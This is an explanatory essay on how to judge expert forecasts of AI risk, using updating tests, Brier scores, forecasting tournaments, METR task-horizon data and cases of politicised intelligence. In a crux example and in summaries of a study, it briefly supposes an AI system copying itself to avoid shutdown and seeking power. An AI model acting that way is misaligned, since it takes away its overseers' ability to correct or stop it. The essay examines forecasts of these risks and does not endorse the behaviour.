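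### Surveys that draw a new sample each time

For each survey, AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published papers, instead of following the same people. In 2022 it invited researchers who had published at only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 replied. In 2023 it expanded this to six venues. The questions were almost identical in both years, and so were the median estimates of extinction risk.

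AI Impacts uses this stability as evidence against the idea that people take part because they recognise the survey. A smaller share of the wider pool could have seen it before, yet the answers were similar. This is reasonable evidence on that point, but it doesn't show that nobody changed their mind. Suppose authors at the two original conferences had raised their average estimate from 14% to 18%, and authors at the four new venues, who made up half of the second sample, averaged 10%. The overall average would be 14% both times.

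Adding venues could also raise the average level of concern, if authors at the new venues were more worried than those at the original two. A fair comparison with 2022 would use only the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML. Even then, many respondents would be different people, because each conference has new authors every year.

New samples also have advantages over closed panels. They don't lose members over time, their respondents haven't spent months answering questions about AI, and they include people who have recently entered the field. If thousands of young researchers join the profession and are more worried than their elders, the profession's average opinion really has changed, even if no individual's has. It would be wrong to report this as experts changing their minds.

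### Whether revisions are predictable

When the same people have answered several times, analysts can check whether their revisions look like responses to evidence. Analysts can do this without knowing what the evidence justified, because good revisions follow certain patterns whatever the subject.

A forecaster who now estimates 10% but expects to estimate 20% next month should move to 20% today. More generally, a forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. Past revisions should therefore not help predict the next one. The economist William Nordhaus set out a test of this kind for economic forecasts in 1987.

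An analyst compares many pairs of successive revisions. If people who have just raised their estimates by 4 points tend to raise them by another 2 next time, they are reacting too slowly, perhaps because they are cautious or don't want to get ahead of their colleagues or employer. If they tend to lower them by 2 points next time, they overreacted at first. The test needs at least three answers from each person, and LEAP has collected only two to its 2040 question.

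The test also has to use each person's revisions, not the group's average. If ten rational people read the same alarming report in ten different months, the average will rise month after month, although each person revised their estimate only once. If everybody becomes more worried after a surprising year, the revision wasn't predictable, because nobody knew beforehand that the year would be surprising. A hundred people reacting to one event provide little more information than one person would.

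Someone estimating the chance of extinction by a fixed date should lower the estimate slightly after every quiet year. If they give a 10% chance of extinction within the next ten years, with the risk spread evenly, then after five quiet years they should give about 5% for the years that remain. These small falls are balanced by a chance of the estimate jumping to 100%, but nobody would be alive to record the jump, so the recorded estimates look like a predictable drift towards reassurance.

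### Whether people move as much as they learn

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a second test, which compares how much people change their minds with how much more certain they become. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty at a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when someone is sure either way. For a rational forecaster, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty.

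Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance and is waiting for a test result. The result has a 1/4 chance of raising the estimate to 30% and a 3/4 chance of lowering it to 3.33%. Weighted by those chances, the two possible estimates average 10%, as they should. The uncertainty starts at 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

| | Rises to 30% | Falls to 3.33% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 3/4 | |
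| Movement | 0.0400 | 0.0044 | 0.0133 |
| Uncertainty afterwards | 0.2100 | 0.0322 | 0.0767 |
| Fall in uncertainty | −0.1200 | 0.0578 | 0.0133 |

The equality follows from a little algebra. If the estimate moves from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). A rational forecaster's average *q* is *p*, so this expression averages zero. When *p* is below 50%, as most estimates of extinction risk are, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty if estimates tend to rise and falls short of it if they tend to drop. The test can therefore detect a community that gradually talks its members into alarm or into calm. If *p* is exactly 50%, the expression is zero whatever *q* is, so the test detects nothing.

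A single ordinary sequence of forecasts can't show that someone is irrational. A perfect forecaster would move to 30% a quarter of the time, even though such a large change toward less certainty looks like overreaction.

A single path is informative on its own only if it swings widely. In the 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69 before the answer is known. Eight swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that. A single path can't show that a forecaster moved too little, because a rational forecaster can become certain through many tiny steps, for example as years pass without a catastrophe.

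Analysts can use averages when they have many questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A rational forecaster's expected movement by the time a question is settled equals their starting uncertainty, so a reader can work out how many independent, settled questions would usually be enough to reach that total.

| Starting estimate | Expected movement per question | Questions needed |
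|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 34 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 64 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 304 |

Questions about extinction won't be settled in time, but the test also works on revised estimates for questions that are still open. For revisions like the one in the worked example, with an average movement of 0.0133, reliable statistics would require at least about 225 independent cases, and detecting a small fault would take more. No panel on AI danger has close to that many, because its members mostly react to the same events.

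Careless answers can also look like excess movement. If each of a person's answers has a random error of about 5 percentage points, the errors add an average of 0.005 to the movement measured at each revision, more than a third of the amount in the worked example. Changing a question's wording between surveys could have a similar effect.

The test applies to probabilities, not to averages such as LEAP's expected level of 8.06, because an expected value can rationally jump around if extreme outcomes are possible. But LEAP's members gave a probability for each level, so an analyst could apply a version of the test that sums movement and uncertainty over all the levels.

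Even good forecasters fail this test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than their learning justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a personal habit. Prices on a large sports betting market came close to passing. An AI panel whose forecasts moved 20% too much would therefore look like ordinary forecasters, and the excess would not be evidence of political or financial influence.

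### Whether the stated reason names evidence

When one person changes their mind, the most useful check is whether they name evidence that could justify the change, as intelligence agencies expect their analysts to do. The safety researcher whose estimate rose from 5% to 25% would fail this check because she could not point to any finding that explained the increase.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, gives much better evidence of a change of mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. This forecast is about AI's abilities rather than its dangers, but the same check, comparing one person's views over time, applies to both.

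Patel gives several pieces of evidence, most from the preceding three months. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. OpenAI reported that the researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel also cites AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

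The evidence varies in quality. OpenAI's figure measures how much its researchers use AI, which could rise more than the speed of their work. Anthropic's figure describes its own product. METR's conclusion is more independent, and mathematicians outside the companies can check a proof.

The weakest step in Patel's argument is the one from mathematics to AI research. He argues that AI companies mostly want methods that work, so the ability to solve well-defined problems should matter even more to them than to mathematicians, who also want new theories. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions, and replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. A critic may still doubt that AI research consists mainly of well-defined problems, but can identify exactly which claim to dispute because Patel gave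 his reasoning instead of only saying that things felt different.

Readers should also check an expert's account of their earlier view against an older record, since people misremember their forecasts. The Limitless Podcast summarised Patel's view in 2025 as a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. That is compatible with his recollection but concerns a different milestone, so the exact size of the change is unclear. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls spending the previous year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn made it less productive. Abandoning a position he had defended in public suggests he is sincere, although a dramatic reversal also attracts listeners.

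The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had announced a similar revision three days before Patel's essay. The two revisions should not count as independent confirmations, because Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel with his research and writing, and both revisions relied on METR's report.

Unlike Patel's explanation, the group's lets readers see how badly its old forecast did. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's report that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If a rival forecast had given it a 40% chance, the observation would favour the rival by at least 10 to 1, and someone who had thought the rival 20% likely to be right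 should now think it at least 71% likely. The surprise is smaller if METR's estimate is too high, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times.

The group had published two earlier revisions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing new measurements and a lower estimate of the ability required, among other reasons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Including November's, three revisions in a row have pointed towards faster progress, though not all for the same milestone. If each direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the group had been reacting too slowly.

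Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that many of the people who changed their forecasts that month were mostly correcting an earlier failure to update, and asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. By the predictability test, anyone who was nearly sure that METR would confirm the companies' claims should have changed their forecast before the report came out. But someone who had discounted those claims because of the companies' motives had good reason to wait for an outside check.

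Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that both errors are common. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An AI forecaster might therefore move their forecast too much with every new model and too little after a major result. These two errors could cancel out in a test of total movement.

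An explanation for a change of mind is more convincing when the person would also have reported disappointing evidence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen good arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant models that succeeded half the time on software tasks of about eight hours. By August that had not happened, although the length of task that models could manage was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the earlier average of 210. Because he named a measure, readers could have checked his reasoning whichever way the result went.

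Good evidence won't necessarily make forecasters agree. In late November 2026, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil debated the chance that AI would improve itself to the point of surpassing every human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Those are odds of about 1 to 4 and better than 1 to 1, so to reach Kokotajlo's estimate, Erdil would need evidence at least four times as likely if AI will pass that point before 2029 as if it won't.

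## Score the forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but many people who make such forecasts have also predicted nearer events, such as how well AI would do in a mathematics competition. Comparing those predictions with what happened can show whether a group tends to err in the direction that serves its interests. The comparison is much weaker evidence about who is right on extinction.

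### The Brier score and signed error

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

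Forecasters who want a good score should say what they believe. If an engineer believes the chance is *p* but states *f*, she should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Only the second part depends on her answer, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. If she believes 20% but writes 5% to please her manager, she should expect to do worse by 0.15², or 0.0225.

Squaring the errors hides their direction. Suppose two groups forecast whether each of 100 AI accidents will happen by a certain date, and 30 of them do. Staff at a safety charity gave every accident a 45% chance, and staff at an AI company gave every accident 15%. Both groups have a mean squared error of 0.2325. Their signed error, the average of forecast minus outcome, is +15 percentage points for the charity and −15 for the company.

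If a group's forecasts consistently miss in the same direction, that is better evidence of bias than large errors are. Hard questions and bad luck also cause large errors, but they don't usually make company staff forecast too low and charity staff too high. A consistent direction is also easier to detect. It would take about 110 independent questions to distinguish the engineer's shaded forecasts from an honest colleague's by their Brier scores, but only about 30 by their signed errors.

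Signed errors can mislead if an unexpected event throws off everyone's forecasts, so comparing the groups matters more than either group's figure. The analyst also has to code the questions so that a positive error always means the same thing, such as that the forecaster expected too much danger.

### Growth and budget forecasts

Official economic forecasts give some of the clearest examples of errors that favor the forecaster's interests. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compares government forecasts from 33 countries with the results. On average, governments expected more growth and healthier budgets than they got. They were more optimistic during booms and when forecasting three years ahead.

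A government that predicts strong growth can spend more without appearing to plan a deficit. The euro area's budget rules gave governments more reason to make such predictions, because a government could meet its target on paper by forecasting that it would. Frankel found that countries under those rules were even more optimistic than the others. Chile avoided the problem by having panels of independent experts supply key estimates for its budget, and its forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms. The errors were larger where governments had more to gain from optimism, which ignorance alone doesn't easily explain, although countries with strict budget rules may also differ in other ways.

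An international body's forecasts can have similar problems. *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) covers the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. The IMF forecast lower inflation for countries that had elections coming up and voted with the United States, its largest shareholder, at the United Nations. It also forecast lower inflation for countries that owed it a lot of money, which made its loans look safer.

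Both studies look for errors that grow with the forecaster's stake, as the research on stock analysts did. For AI, a researcher could compare a laboratory's forecasts in the months before a share sale with those it makes at quieter times, and do the same for a charity's forecasts before a fundraising campaign.

### Political experts and intelligence analysts

The best-known long-run study of expert forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which 284 specialists gave probabilities for political and economic events. The specialists did better than undergraduates but were overconfident, and the better statistical models beat even the best specialists. Experience didn't improve their forecasts, and liberals and conservatives were about equally accurate. Style of reasoning mattered more, with "foxes", who drew on many ideas, doing better than "hedgehogs", who explained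 most things with one big theory.

Canadian intelligence analysts did far better. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from a government unit's reports between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numbers to their judgments, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074.

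A Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the events' overall frequency as the probability. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't, and miscalibration is the squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The Canadians' score was 0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (miscalibration) = 0.074. Their forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

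The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts towards the extremes, for instance from 75% to 90% and from 25% to 10%, made them much better calibrated. The analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to professional caution. If AI panels behave the same way, they will hedge most on the judgments readers most need.

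The analysts' average signed error of less than one percentage point doesn't rule out political bias, because a "yes" was good news for ministers on some questions and bad news on others. If analysts had been 10 points too high on 50 forecasts of good news and 10 points too low on 50 forecasts of bad news, their average signed error would have been zero. Mandel and Barnes compared the forecasts by the analyst's experience and by difficulty, importance and time frame. To test for political bias, they would also have had to record which outcome ministers wanted.

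Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warn against comparing the Canadians' scores with those in Tetlock's study. Tetlock's experts were anonymous, and they did worst on forecasts that were often about events five or more years away. The Canadians were accountable for their forecasts, 96% of which were about events less than a year away. More than half of those forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. In a desert city where it rains on 5% of days, anyone can score 0.0475 by saying 5% every day. In a city where it rains on half of all days, saying 50% every day scores 0.25. Brier scores are therefore only comparable between people who answered the same questions.

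Tetlock and Mellers also point out that the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although missing a disaster is usually worse than raising a false alarm. An analyst who gave each of 100 dangers a 0% chance would have a nearly perfect score of 0.01 even if one of them, a world war, happened. Someone who dismisses every possible AI disaster could likewise keep an excellent record until one happened.

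A follow-up suggests that forecasts can lose much of their accuracy when readers interpret the analysts' words. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about a decade of the Canadian research and again finds high accuracy and underconfidence, whether or not the analysts gave numbers. But accuracy fell substantially when Mandel and Irwin replaced the analysts' verbal terms with the probabilities that readers took them to mean. A panel that calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" could therefore have good judgment and still mislead a minister who takes the word to mean 1% when the panel meant 20%.

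### The existential risk tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied these methods to threats to humanity. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had come due, and the organisers scored the answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

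The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. The figures come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the scoring.

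| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The ratio measures how strongly each result favours the experts' forecasts. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress should think the experts about 79% likely to be right after the Olympiad result. Multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1, but that greatly exaggerates the evidence. The same advances in language models helped produce all four results, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

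Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier test. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters' forecasts were too low by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

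Superforecasters have no obvious financial interest in slow AI progress, so this is a good example of a lean without a financial motive. Their method may explain it, since assuming slow change works well for most questions about politics but badly for a technology that is improving quickly.

The tournament's domain experts forecast climate technology less accurately than its superforecasters. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their more accurate AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect specialists'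 general enthusiasm for technology, which happened to match the pace of progress in AI.

### What a track record can support

Over all 38 questions, the two groups had nearly the same accuracy, though the superforecasters did worse on AI. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. These results undermine a common argument for low estimates of extinction risk, that superforecasters have the best records and consider extinction unlikely.

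The experts' AI forecasts were closer to the outcomes, but this is also weak evidence that they are right to worry more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters did not consistently favour either side.

Accuracy may still matter to long-term judgment despite that result. Few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and many concerned rare events or slow-changing quantities, so a real link could easily have gone unnoticed. Just before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting contests are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

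A track record can still rule some people out. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Comparing experts with a simple rule is also useful, because individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat predictions that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so a group's median is usually a better guide than its most famous member.

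More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Another year of human survival likewise barely favours a low estimate of extinction risk over a high one.

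### Forecasts of AI's task length in 2026

METR's benchmark offers quicker feedback. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours is likely to complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than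 seven months left in the year.

People who work on AI risk have made the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, up from a previous best of about five.

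The measurement behind that revision had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model could have been barely better than the old one or already beyond Cotra's range for the whole year. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. Of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time.

The benchmark was much higher by late November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Faisal, citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

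To compare this with the panel's forecast, a reader has to convert between success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β),

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.8 it is a little over a sixth. If a working week of 40 hours is the current 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would then be about 7 to 10 hours. That is two or three times what the median expert and superforecaster predicted for the end of the year, although METR's newer set of tasks makes the comparison rough.

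Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts, all of which were apparently too low. The three groups have very different stakes in AI, so a surprise common to all of them explains the error better than employers' influence does. The superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

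Not everyone has underestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario by some of the most worried forecasters, described specific advances for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. They were grading their own work, but they took their headline figure from the less flattering of two methods; the other gave an average of 75% and a median of 84% from the start. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. A critic who cited only the first result, or a supporter who cited only the last, would give a false impression of the group's record.

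The measuring tool can also change after people make their forecasts. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published horizons, and it considers measurements above 16 hours from its older set of tasks unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling rate barely depended on how long METR assumed each task took people. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the Mythos preview, that would mean a range of about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours, which is far wider than the gaps between the panel's groups.

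Some critics doubt that the benchmark measures anything close to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. One extrapolation of METR's trend to September gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI.

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that AI does worse on messy ones. Naam also lists possible replies to his argument, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data. A forecaster can be right about METR's tasks and wrong about office work. Readers should therefore score the question as written and decide separately whether the benchmark tracks the danger they care about.

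### Questions that opponents choose together

People who disagree about extinction can agree in advance which nearer events would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff helped find the concerned experts.

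The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned expert began with 25%. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Three of the six concerned experts who lowered their estimates said they did so partly because of something outside the discussions, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

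The participants looked for cruxes, the questions due to be answered by 2030 that would move their estimates the most. For each possible crux, a person writes down the chance of a "yes" and their estimate of the chance of catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". To be consistent, the average of those two estimates, weighted by the chances of "yes" and "no", must equal the person's present estimate.

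In an invented example, two experts forecast whether an independent evaluator will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The concerned expert thinks this is 60% likely, and the sceptic thinks it is 10% likely.

| Estimate of catastrophe | Now | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 20% | 26% | 11% |
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 0.75% | 0.05% |
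| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 25.3 | 11.0 |

A "no" would nearly halve the gap in percentage points. A "yes" would widen it, even though the sceptic's estimate would become six times as high, because the concerned expert's estimate would rise by more points. Measuring disagreement in percentage points therefore hides most of the change in the sceptic's estimate. The ratio between the two estimates would fall from about 167:1 to about 35:1 after a "yes".

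The real cruxes were much weaker than this. One of the best, a similar question about whether METR or another evaluator would find dangerous capabilities, was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5. The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned experts' best questions were mostly about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

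Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. The Institute thinks this is probably because a change among people they trust would be a sign of new information. That is a sensible way to learn, but it also means a community could change or keep its views as a group when few of its members have examined the evidence.

Writing these numbers down lets readers test sincerity without knowing anyone's motives. If the evaluator reports a "yes" and the sceptic stays at 0.12%, or reports a "no" and the concerned expert stays at 20%, the person whose estimate didn't change should explain why. New evidence could justify keeping the estimate, but without it, the estimate probably rests on something other than the reasons the person gave.

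Most of the study's questions come due in 2030, so most of its forecasts can't be scored yet. AI's rapid progress since 2023 has resolved little of the two groups' disagreement, because neither group treated progress in most AI capabilities as a strong crux. The sceptics already gave a 90% chance, and the concerned experts an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

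They disagreed far more about what would follow. The median concerned expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a terrible outcome in the next thousand years at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, counting a wider range of outcomes that included very low human well-being. Much of their dispute about extinction this century is therefore about how soon disaster would come and what form it would take, and the result of a school mathematics contest can do little to resolve that.

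## Audit the text with the standards of intelligence analysis

Even forecasters with excellent records can write a misleading report, or an official can rewrite their report to mislead, so readers need a way to examine the text itself. Intelligence agencies have some of the most detailed rules for this because their analysts also make uncertain judgments about danger for leaders who may want a particular answer. Their history also includes well-documented cases of politicisation.

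### Four ways to bend an assessment

*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) distinguishes four types of politicisation. Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked at the White House under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and she strongly criticises Trump's treatment of the agencies. She credits Joshua Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts* with identifying the common cause, arguing that politicisation usually starts when a leader oversells a policy. The leader has staked their credibility on a threat and needs the analysis to match.

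| Type | How it works | Traces to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | A superior changes the conclusion, or appoints someone who will | Differences between drafts, written orders, a sudden change of author |
| Indirect pressure | Nobody gives an order, but repeated requests and the choice of questions make the desired answer obvious | Several requests about one conclusion, leading questions |
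| Cherry-picking | Officials leave the assessment alone but publicise only the evidence that suits them | Public claims stronger than the full assessment, missing dissents, documents without sources |
| Retaliation | Leaders punish people for unwelcome conclusions | Dismissals, fewer reports, subjects that analysts stop covering |

The standard example of direct manipulation is a 1967 dispute over the number of enemy fighters in Vietnam. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, reduced the estimates to show progress, over the objections of the CIA analyst Samuel Adams. Months later, the scale of the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, showed that the reduced estimates were too low. Curlee describes a smaller case from her own experience in Baghdad in 2005, when a general who was about to brief the president deleted a graph on her laptop showing that attacks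 were rising, and she printed the result. Anyone with the earlier file could have seen the change, which is why she considers direct manipulation the easiest type to recognise, though perhaps the rarest.

Indirect pressure is harder to prove, because analysts who give in can tell themselves that they were persuaded. Curlee cites the 1970s, when the Nixon and Ford administrations pushed for harsher judgments of the Soviet nuclear arsenal without ordering them. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside experts to reassess the secret evidence in an exercise called Team B. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, was made up mostly of people who already thought the official estimates too mild, and it reached more alarming conclusions.

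Asking for a second opinion was reasonable, since the agencies had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s. But a panel chosen because its members distrusted the agencies' estimates could hardly test whether that distrust was justified. Bush could have added another panel of people who thought the estimates were too alarming. A government that appoints only worried experts or only relaxed ones to review an AI assessment makes the same mistake.

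Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an office in the Pentagon passed raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels. The public heard the fabricated claims of an informant code-named Curveball and a disputed judgment about Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, while the dissents stayed secret. Curlee treats this as the textbook case of cherry-picking, but politics was not the only problem. Zulauf (2021), in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, writes that the analysts also relied on poor evidence and failed to challenge their own assumptions. From 2018 to 2021 he was the intelligence agencies' ombudsman, who hears analysts' complaints about bias.

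Cherry-picked documents often lack the details readers need to judge them. In July 2026, the White House released intelligence to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. Curlee points out that a three-page CIA note on China had no date, serial number, authoring office, description of its sources or terms of probability. A more equivocal CIA note on Venezuela in the same release had all of these. The gaps leave readers with almost no way to tell whether the claims about China were true or false.

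Curlee's examples of retaliation are all recent. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the security clearances of 51 former officers who had spoken about Russian election interference, and the Director of National Intelligence revoked 37 more that August. Many jobs outside government require a clearance, so losing it can end a career. Retaliation may leave no trace in any report, because its main effect is to deter other analysts from writing warnings.

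### The Venezuela assessment of 2025

One recent dispute left an unusually full public record, including the final assessment and emails from the official who wanted it changed. In early 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The council combines the views of all the American intelligence agencies. Curlee, who passed on the request, writes that its wording closely followed that of the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets the president deport citizens of a country that is invading the United States. A "yes" would have been very useful to the administration.

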